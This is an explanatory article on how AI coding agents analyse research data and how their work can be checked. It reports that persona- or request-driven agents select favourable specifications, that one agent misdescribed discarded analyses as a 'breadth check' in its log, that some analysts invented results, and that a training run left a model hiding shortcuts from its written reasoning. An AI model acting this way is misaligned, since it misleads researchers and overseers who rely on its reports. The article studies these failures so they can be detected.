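An agent that reads 9999 as a wage has clearly made a mistake, but many other choices in a study have no single right answer. In the school-lunch study, a researcher might choose among three measures of attendance, four sensible sets of control variables, three ways to handle missing values, two definitions of the sample and two statistical models. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 specifications, and a careful referee might accept any of them.

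Methodologists call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". It does most harm when the results guide the choices. In p-hacking, the deliberate version, a researcher tries one analysis after another until the p-value falls below 0.05. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a less deliberate version, the "garden of forking paths". *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises the argument that data-dependent choices can invalidate a p-value even when the researcher runs only one test.

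Suppose free lunches don't affect attendance among younger or older pupils. A researcher plots the data, notices a bigger change among older pupils and tests only that group. If the two groups are independent, the chance of a significant result is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, instead of 5%. The researcher can truthfully report running only one test, but the chance is the same as if they had tested both groups and reported the better result.

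### Human teams with the same data

Several projects have measured the disagreement by giving many teams the same dataset and question. The best-known, published in 2018 by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, had 29 teams test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 11% lower than those of lighter-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

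In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded the teams' choices in detail but still could not explain 95.2% of the variance in the estimates. A third project, in finance, found that the spread between 164 teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. Such projects are rare because they take so much work. Gao and Xiao (2026) point out in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the finance project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

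The influence of analysts' own opinions is less clear. Neither the red-card study nor the original immigration study found a strong link between what analysts believed beforehand and what they reported. But George Borjas and Breznau did find one when they reanalysed the immigration study in 2026. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, while pro-immigration teams tended to report the opposite. The two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

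Experimenters can't randomly assign opinions to human researchers, so a comparison of researchers with different opinions may also reflect differences in training or discipline. With an AI agent, an experimenter can change one paragraph of the prompt, keep everything else fixed and run the analysis again.

### Five personas and 4,946 runs

Bertran and colleagues did this with three datasets: the red-card data, data from an experiment on how AI assistance affects the time programmers take, and US election survey data, which they used for a question about television news and political attitudes. They fixed the estimand for each dataset so that analysts could not disagree simply by measuring different quantities. The analysts were four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In each run, the model had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a statistical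 model, estimate the effect and state whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

The prompts gave the analysts five personas. A separate model then read the transcript of every run and rejected runs with invented output, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

| Persona | What the prompt conveyed | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
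| Standard | Nothing either way | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Find support within conventional practice | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Explore freely, in the manner of p-hacking | 57% |

Among runs that passed, analyses of the election surveys disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The persona also changed the conclusions, as the share of runs in which the hypothesis was judged supported differed between the negative and the strongly confirmation-seeking persona by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming experiment.

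Most of that gap comes from what the analysts were asked to do rather than the beliefs they were assigned, since the negative and positive personas differed only modestly. The audit rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The remaining runs had also searched for a favourable result, but their analyses looked sound.

### Ten rounds with an opinion

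Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, followed how agents search through possible analyses. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 agents with each. In each persona, they stated a belief in a short paragraph and then told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result.

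Each agent worked for ten rounds, fitting ten specifications per round with the results of all earlier rounds in its context. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The opposing agents got nearly identical results in round 1, but the gap widened from round to round and again when the agents picked their final result. In one case from Miao and colleagues' records, two agents got almost the same negative estimate for immigration. The anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries probably distorted it and planned further adjustments. Either response is reasonable on its own, but an agent that looks for problems only when a result contradicts its position will end up with results that support that position.

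Pro- and anti-immigration agents also tended to choose different measures of immigration. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

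On the immigration question, the final gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap of 0.028. Miao and colleagues then repeated the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among the surveys, so that a country's immigration level was unrelated to its citizens' answers. If the groups had disagreed on the real data only because one found a true relationship that the other missed, shuffling should have removed the gap. A gap of 0.008 remained, far more than chance would produce, so the agents' choices alone were enough to produce different conclusions. The gap was larger on the real data, probably because the measures differ more systematically there and give an agent more to choose from.

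A reviewer would have had trouble telling which reports came from a slanted search. An agent running a different company's model passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), with no significant difference between opposing personas. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority of them passed 31 (78%). All the reviewers saw a summary of one specification, about as detailed as in a published paper, that did not mention the other 99 specifications.

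However, "sound" is a loose standard here, because the average human reviewer passed only 69% of the analyses and the reviewers often disagreed with one another. An AI agent had also repaired faulty standard errors before the review. The prompts were also less neutral than they first appear. Every round began with an instruction to recall "your perspective on this research question", and the personas included instructions for agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible and important.

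### Newer models respond to requests more than beliefs

In November 2026, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026). The results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much the same as before. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona, and the average difference between the two sides was close to zero.

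*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues) had already reported a similar result in June 2026. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration question, 20 times each per prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy changed which specifications they ran, but the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. In the human data, the average was −0.001 for neutral teams and −0.013 for anti-immigration teams.

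Alizadeh and colleagues' result may conflict with Miao and colleagues' partly because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, and that average can stay the same even when an agent picks an unusual estimate to report. They also compared one stated belief with no stated belief, rather than two opposing beliefs. But Gunsilius and colleagues used Miao and colleagues' design, so much of the difference between their results must come from the newer models.

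The same models are much easier to influence with a request. Alizadeh and colleagues' third prompt asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, while Codex went only from three runs to five. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its conclusions. The share that was significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Anyone who looked only at those estimates would have concluded that the prompt had little effect.

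Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as significantly negative results for four of six outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 20 confirmatory runs ended in support, including at least six of the eight with a rule. Some of those had adopted looser rules.

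Gunsilius and colleagues made a milder, more ordinary request. They simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and GPT-6-Luna, which had ignored its persona in the immigration experiment, in 97 of 99. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If all 18 measures were independent, testing each once would give at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets, so Luna must have searched more widely, for example by varying the sample or the controls.

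Researchers often make requests such as "find the most interesting result in these data," which contain no opinion that a careful model could ignore.

### Disagreement without personas

Gao and Xiao found that agents disagree even when nobody gives them an opinion or asks for a striking result. They followed the design of the 164-team finance study and had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock-market fund from 2015 to 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

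The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variance. Agents that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be correct, since a fund whose price rises can trade fewer shares for more money. Most of the disagreement would have disappeared if the researchers had specified the measure in their question.

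Other disagreements were more fundamental. One measure of market efficiency uses the correlation between successive price changes. Agents that used only the size of this correlation found a typical trend of +1.6% a year, while those that also kept its sign found −0.6%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would probably not think to ask about the other.

Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on every report and then let the agents revise. The spread of estimates stayed almost the same on all six hypotheses. About 42% of the agents changed their measure, but they moved away from the typical estimate slightly more often than towards it. Reviewers could suggest another defensible choice but had no grounds for declaring one choice the best.

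In the last stage, each agent read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that moved towards a common measure, the spread then fell by 80 to 99%, seemingly because they imitated what they read. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a persuasive argument for one measure, most agents that switched should have switched in the same direction. Agreement between agents that have read one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

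### Do coding agents make research more alike?

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the worry that studies might all come to look the same if thousands of researchers hand their analysis to the same few models. In some respects, they found the opposite. Across 20 runs, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, about three times as many as Codex (359) or 20 randomly chosen human teams (342). The agents' estimates mostly fell in the same range as the human ones. In roughly 857,000 comparisons between the groups, no two specifications matched on all 174 recorded choices.

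The number of estimates is a poor measure of variety because an agent can produce 50 small variations on one idea. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of specifications, dividing the number of choices they shared by the number of choices made in either one. The typical overlap was about 0.45 among the human teams' specifications and among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. Codex's specifications were clearly more uniform than the human teams' by this measure, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe the two as equally diverse.

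Both agents also left out options that people use. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. A quarter used models that treat people as grouped within countries and years, which Claude Code did in one run and Codex in none. In Gao and Xiao's study, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, while 58% of the human finance teams had calculated relative changes instead. (The wording of the instructions may have encouraged a trend.)

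Agents running different models tend to choose different measures. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used correlations between successive price changes, while every agent running Claude Opus used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The spread on the volume question fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, although the evidence was no better. If everyone in a field used Codex, their estimates of trading volume would nearly agree, and they might mistake that agreement for a robust finding when it came from a shared choice of measure.

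So agents' analyses vary a good deal, but they leave out some of what human researchers do. Using models from several companies widens the range of analyses, and a person who knows the field can add options that all the models miss.

### Two readings of cheap analysis

At Miao and colleagues' prices, one specification costs less than two cents to run. Someone who wants a particular answer can now run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, keep the one that best supports it, and publish it with clean code and a sensible rationale. An honest researcher can also end up publishing a selectively chosen result by asking the agent for the strongest one and never opening its log.

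The log may not help much either. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead a briefing with "the most compelling finding". The agent estimated the effect of immigration on six kinds of welfare support and reported the one about unemployment because it had "the clearest negative estimate". A pro-immigration group would have hoped for the opposite, so the agent had chosen the result for its strength rather than to suit its client's politics. Yet in its log, the agent described the other five regressions as a "breadth check".

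The same low prices let researchers report every defensible result instead of one. A specification curve sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, shows each with its confidence interval, and marks underneath which choices produced it. Multiverse analysis is the broader term for running all the defensible combinations of choices. Both methods are older than coding agents, but before them someone had to list and program the alternatives by hand.

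For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled more than 6,000 specifications from both personas and 20 neutral agents, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative, and the choices behind a specification predicted the sign of its estimate quite accurately. Such a curve shows that the answer leans negative and depends heavily on how one measures immigration, which a single published estimate would not have shown.

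Gao and Xiao applied the idea to ten published papers from a management journal. In their system, one agent lists the alternatives, a second rules out invalid ones and decides how to calculate significance, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the code. The first two finish before the system estimates any alternative, so the results can't influence the list. The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost its significance, and for two papers no specification preserved both. In one case, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. A typical paper cost $56 to assess.

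These rates do not describe published research in general, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random. They chose three others while building the system and two for their subject. A count of specifications also gives an awkward but valid choice the same weight as the one most experts would make. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends the approach to 324 papers. In that study, the agents that rebuild and review the data are not allowed to estimate the treatment effect, which keeps them from shaping the data to get a particular result.

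A curve can still be too narrow, because it contains only the alternatives somebody thought of. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the list of categories prepared for them, and that at least one of the unlisted choices changed a conclusion. Balaji and colleagues' tool instead builds the list from the agents' code, so it can find choices nobody anticipated, as long as at least one agent made them.

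### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a number that locates one reported result on such a curve. A p-value imagines new data while the analysis stays fixed. Their m-value, short for "multiverse value", imagines new analyses while the data stay fixed. Let $T(A)$ be the result of analysis $A$, $t_0$ the reported result, and $\Pi$ a distribution of analyses that somebody might reasonably have run. Then

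$$m = 2 \min\{\Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \leq t_0],\ \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \geq t_0]\}.$$

The m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. The share is doubled because the reported result could have been extreme in either direction. If researchers picked their analyses at random from $\Pi$, 5% of those analyses would have an m-value below 0.05.

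Nobody can observe $\Pi$ directly, because people rarely record the analyses they discard. The Agentic Bootstrap estimates it with agents. A language model writes personas with opposing and neutral views, and each persona runs many times. The software logs every specification, a reviewing agent removes the invalid ones, and the rest serve as the estimate of $\Pi$. For the immigration question, this cost about $100.

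In an invented example, a paper reports that a training course raises annual wages by $2,600. Agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same data. Six give a gain of $2,600 or more, and the other 194 give less. The smaller share is 6/200, or 0.03, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.06. The published figure is close to the edge of what other analysts would have found, whatever its p-value.

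Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications that human teams had reported in the immigration study. One had a test statistic large enough to give a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03. Of all the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

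There are more innocent explanations. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and results from those models may fall outside the agents' range without anyone picking them for effect. Miao and colleagues had an agent repair or remove the faulty analyses in the reference set but took the human results as reported. If some teams had miscalculated their standard errors, their test statistics would look extreme for that reason alone.

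### How far the m-value depends on the agents

The training example can also show how much the answer depends on the prompts. Suppose half of the 200 analyses came from agents told that training works and half from agents told that it doesn't.

| Analyses used for comparison | Gain of $2,600 or more | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 200 | 0.06 |
| Agents told that training works | 5 of 100 | 0.10 |
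| Agents told that it does not | 1 of 100 | 0.02 |

Every row uses the same paper and data. A critic could bring the m-value below 0.05 by running only sceptical agents, and the paper's author could raise it by adding enthusiastic ones. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the personas, prompts and software, and say that anyone who reports an m-value should report them too. Gunsilius and colleagues make this dependence their main criticism.

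The choice of model may matter less, at least within the same generation. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with Codex and GPT-5.4, it agreed with the original on 93% of the classifications above and below 0.05. But two models can miss the same analyses, and the rerun with newer models suggests that personas may no longer lead agents to results at the ends of the curve. A reference set built with such personas could be too narrow, which would make ordinary results look extreme.

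A large number of analyses can also make a result look more precise than it is. With 200 independent analyses, the m-value of 0.06 would have a standard error of about 0.024. But specifications from the same run build on one another, and 200 of them could come from just two runs. Because of this dependence, Miao and colleagues, whose 4,392 specifications came from 60 runs, calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

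Even a perfectly measured m-value would not show whether a result is true. If 199 analyses compare volunteers with everyone else and one accounts for who volunteered, the best analysis may have the smallest m-value. A result in the middle of the curve can also be wrong if all the analyses share a flaw. The m-value is most useful as a prompt to ask which choice made a result unusual and whether there was a good reason for that choice.

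It also can't show whether an agent chose its analysis because of the result. Gunsilius and colleagues designed a different test for that, which keeps the prompt fixed and changes the data. They draw many smaller samples from the dataset and run the agent's final analysis on each. They then sort the samples by whether that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original, and let a fresh agent start from scratch on samples of both kinds. If $u$ is the original p-value, and fresh agents choose the same analysis with frequency $a_1$ on the favourable samples and $a_0$ on the others, the corrected p-value is

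$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

When the two frequencies are equal, the agent was not responding to the result, and the formula returns $u$.

For the think-tank briefing, $u$ was 0.0123. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.03. The agent had selected its result partly for its strength, but the result remained significant. The replays detected this selection, but the m-value, which is based on the spread of analyses, missed it. It was an unremarkable 0.23, calculated from 811 analyses by agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts.

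On the simulated trials with no effects, this correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But the corrected test has less power. It detected a real effect of the programme 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance. It also takes a lot of computation, with 240 replays for each result. The method assumes that the researcher did not rewrite the prompt after seeing earlier results, since the researcher, unlike the agent, cannot start again with no memory of them.

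## How the work can be checked

Replaying an agent's choices can show that it picked an analysis because of the result it gave. It would not reveal that the agent had mistaken the code 9999 for a wage, or that a cited paper contains nothing about wages. Those problems need other checks, and each kind of check supports a different claim about the work.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What it can miss |
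|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code behaves as specified in the cases tried | Thinking of the right cases | Cases nobody thought of |
| Clean re-run | The reported numbers follow from the code and data | Computing time | Mistakes in the code or data |
| Source links | A claim has support | Reading the source | Mistakes in the source |
| Formal proof checking | A theorem follows from its assumptions | Translating the proof | Assumptions that do not hold |
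| Experiment or new data | A finding holds beyond the original data | Months or years of work | Flaws that both studies share |

### What each check involves

A test runs the code on a case whose answer the researcher already knows. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, quote a researcher who made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the AI's code on them. For the study of training and wages, a file of six invented workers, two with missing wages, would be enough. Such a test takes minutes to write, and the harness can repeat it after every change. But it would expose the 9999 problem only if whoever wrote it knew to put 9999s in the file. If the agent writes both the code and the test, the same misreading of the payroll documentation can affect both, and the faulty code will pass.

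For a clean re-run, somebody copies the raw data and scripts to a machine with none of the agent's working files, runs everything in order and compares the output with the report. Numbers the agent invented or carried over from an older version will not appear in the new output. The Kempner Institute advises researchers to log the prompts, code, data versions, tool outputs and random seeds (the starting values for random number generators) that a run depends on. If a language model labelled the data, a second run may produce different labels, so the researcher also needs to save the original labels.

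Many research systems do not allow even this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% came with code, but only 38% also came with the data and software environment others would need to re-run it.

Source links connect a statement to the paper, table or code behind it, but somebody still has to read the source. When writing their article, Lotz and Wenzel had an agent search the literature and return verbatim quotations from the full texts. They still found one-sided assessments and wrong author names, and they read every work they cited.

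Formal proof checkers such as Lean, which AutoOPT uses, reject faulty arguments even when they are persuasive. According to Google DeepMind, some mathematics cannot yet be written in a form these programs can check. The company's Aletheia system instead uses one model to write proofs and another to criticise them in ordinary language. In February 2026 Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result in that challenge, but a critic of this kind can make mistakes. Both methods help less with empirical studies. For example, Lean could confirm that a difference in averages gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of training if the firm assigned places at random, but it could not confirm that the firm did so.

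The researcher needs new observations to find out whether a result holds elsewhere. The firm could assign places on the course by lottery. If wages vary as much as before, it would need about 510 workers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 140, and the researcher would then have to wait for the wage data. Biologists face similar delays, since automated laboratories are expensive and cells take time to grow whoever runs the experiment. New data can also repeat an old flaw. If the trained workers at a second firm are volunteers too, the two studies may agree because volunteers differ from other workers, not because the course raises wages.

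### Defining success in advance

Lotz and Wenzel argued in September 2026 that the time agents save depends on how much of the checking a computer can do. Agents produce code, text and analyses faster than people can read them, but an output becomes a reliable result only once it has been checked. Lotz and Wenzel conclude that the gains are greatest where people can define correct behaviour in advance and test it automatically, as in much of programming. The researcher's job then moves from reading code to deciding what the test should require.

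The argument rests on examples and earlier studies, without measurements of the gains in different kinds of work. It fits cases such as the security software that agents wrote with an automatic prover checking their work. But METR's experience with cheating models suggests that the test must also be hard to game.

Lotz and Wenzel propose checking the tools when nobody can write a test for the final result. A laboratory that has tested an analyser against reference standards does not re-check it at every use. A research group could treat modules with a fixed task the same way, such as a database query or a program that counts cells in an image, if the test data represent the data the module will later receive.

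This does not test which modules the agent chooses to call or which inputs it gives them. If a group has approved ten modules, a sequence of five calls can take 100,000 forms even before counting different inputs, so the group cannot test them all. Even if every module works perfectly, the agent could still merge this year's training list with last year's wages.

Lotz and Wenzel know of no criterion by which software could classify the choices an agent makes when combining several databases as right or wrong. People have to judge them, which is faster when the agent documents its intermediate steps. Their example is a decision-support system for cancer treatment, in which an agent calls image-analysis models, searches databases and gives a source for each step. A doctor can check how the results fit together without reconstructing all of the model's reasoning.

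### Evidence chains

An evidence chain extends this idea from single steps to a whole paper. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to its source. A citation must lead to a real publication that matches its description, a number must lead to a recorded output, and a description of a method must lead to the code. A conclusion must follow from claims that have their own evidence chains.

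In the wage study, the chain for "training raises wages by 140" would run from the sentence to a line in a log, then to a particular version of a script, and then to the wage file. The chain wouldn't flag the 9999s, but a suspicious reader could follow it to the file that contains them.

Meng and colleagues' system builds the chains before it writes the paper. It drafts an outline in which each factual claim carries a tag pointing to a record. A program confirms that the records exist and that the scores match them, and a model checks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons. The system corrects or drops whatever fails, then writes the full text and checks it again, because rewording can change a claim. It checks citations only against the cited papers' abstracts, so it may miss an error about a detail that the abstract leaves out.

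The team also audited 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, 15 from each of five automated research systems, including its own. It re-ran the submitted solutions, looked up the references, and had models compare each method section with the code.

| Check | Four other systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score matches a re-run | As few as 42% of papers | 12 of 12 |
| References that do not exist | Up to 21% | 0 of 337 |
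| Method section matches the code | 20 to 80% of papers | 14 of 15 |

The last row is the most alarming because the audit allowed simplified descriptions and counted only fundamentally different algorithms as mismatches. In the worst system, four out of five papers described a method that the code did not use. ScientistOne's own results are less surprising, since the same team designed both the system and the audit around one standard. All five problems also had an official scorer, which most empirical questions lack.

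An agent might try 100 specifications and report only one. Even a perfect chain from the published estimate to its code and data would not show the other 99. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore recommends also recording the candidates, their scores, the decisions to keep or reject them, and every human intervention.

### Auditors that read the whole record

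A second agent can follow the links and look for problems. Bertran and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and score 13 aspects of each analysis. In pilot runs, some analysts had invented all their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Both kinds of report could look convincing on their own, so the researchers saw that they needed an auditor.

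Queen and colleagues measured how much access to the record helps. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on variable stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. With the record, the auditor's average F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its accusations that were correct, was 0.965 out of 1. If it made no false accusations, it found about 23 of the 25. With only the report, its score fell to 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim. At that score, it found at most about eight of the 25.

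The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors did less well with the records of Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent. All three auditors of one altered claim missed that it no longer included a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was in the record, but scattered across separate experiments. Similarly, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that full transcripts raised the share of flaws that one model found in a benchmark from 83.3% to 91.7%, but the benefit was inconsistent on a second benchmark that had only summaries.

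Planted errors of this kind contradict the record, so an auditor can find them by comparison. When an agent mistakes the placeholder 9999 for a real wage, the code, the log and the report all agree, so the auditor has to recognise that the analysis itself is wrong. Queen and colleagues caution that their scores do not measure scientific correctness.

Another experiment tested whether audit agents help human reviewers. Eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in a paper about the protein task. Four had only the paper and its code, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the run's record and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the comparison can't show how much the agent and the record each helped. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 19 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real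 flaws, but someone would have to check which ones were false alarms. In one case the agent withdrew an accusation after a reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

Model-based judges agree with experts fairly often when the question is precise. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for brain-imaging research, a hand check confirmed 261 of 272 automated verdicts (96%). None of the 11 disagreements switched a claim between supported and unsupported. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model's annotations matched those of experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts matched each other 92.6% of the time.

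Broader judgements are harder to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compared a model's ratings with researchers' ratings. The two matched exactly on 90.6% of 160 scores for the completeness and validity of data analyses, with the model slightly more lenient. They matched on only half of the ratings of how much work people had delegated to AI, although they never differed by more than one level on a five-level scale. Agreement may also overstate the model's accuracy if the expert sees its verdict first.

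Two models can also agree because they share a misconception. Suppose an analysis contains 100 errors and the model auditing it catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it misses 10. If half come from a misconception it shares with the model that did the analysis, it misses those 50 and 5 of the others, 55 in total.

Bertran and colleagues' auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of their four analysts. The auditor rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have overlooked mistakes it would have made itself, and the rejection rates don't show which. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated system for pooling the results of earlier studies, uses an Anthropic model to audit OpenAI's. Its auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers passed an initial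 screening. Using models from two companies probably reduces the overlap in their mistakes, but both may have learned the same misconception from the scientific literature.

A simple program catches some errors more reliably than a second model does. In under 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the analyst got the direction of the result wrong, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a few lines of code that compared the estimate's sign with the prediction.

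### What the record leaves out

People can rarely read a long run in full. Reading the 42,000 lines of code in an average Kosmos run would take 70 hours at ten lines a minute. Lotz and Wenzel consider the records of complex agents too long for human review. They add that a model's written reasoning may omit what drove its answer. In research they cite, social biases influenced models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

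Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these measures cover the same behaviour, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

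Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the model's reasoning, so the reasoning is worth searching. But finding no mention of a shortcut doesn't prove that the model took none. The harness's log of commands and outputs is better evidence. If an agent deletes 40 rows, the log includes the command, whatever reason the agent gives.

The log of one run also omits earlier attempts. A researcher may have tried five prompts and kept the last. Preregistration limits this freedom by requiring the researcher to file a dated plan, with the hypothesis and the analysis, before seeing the data. Agents make it easier to cheat when the dataset already exists, because a trial analysis takes minutes and the date on the plan does not prove that nobody ran one first. A plan is more convincing if it is filed before the data exist. Any plan also needs to state which results will count as support for the hypothesis.

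Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their exact prompts, as they would code and data. One of their own prompts told the AI analyst to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not to mention the nature of the exercise in its report. Journals already require authors to disclose substantial use of AI, as the Kempner Institute notes, but a statement that only names the software would not reveal such an instruction. Researchers would also have to disclose the runs they abandoned.

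### How researchers checked in 2025

Everyday checking has been much more informal. In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues collected 527 accounts from researchers, each describing one programming task done with AI and how the researcher had judged the result. They could classify 506 of the accounts.

| Method of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
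| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mentioned only one method of checking. People adapted their checks to the task to some extent. Running the code was the only check in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, where the aim was often only to get rid of an error message. It was the only check in 7 of 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing, where some researchers compared results with textbook examples or hand calculations, and in 26 of 121 accounts of data handling, where silent errors are a particular danger.

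The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to which methods they reported using or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. A colleague who says they are sure the code is right may therefore have checked it thoroughly or hardly at all.

Respondents may have left out some of the steps they took, and nearly all of them worked in the United States. The survey is also old for this subject. About 62% of respondents mainly used ChatGPT, and only seven named Claude Code. Running the code was the most common check in 2025, but a coding agent now usually does this before the researcher sees a result.

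### A checking plan for one delegated analysis

In an invented example, a researcher wants an agent to estimate how free school lunches affect attendance, using records from 80 districts.

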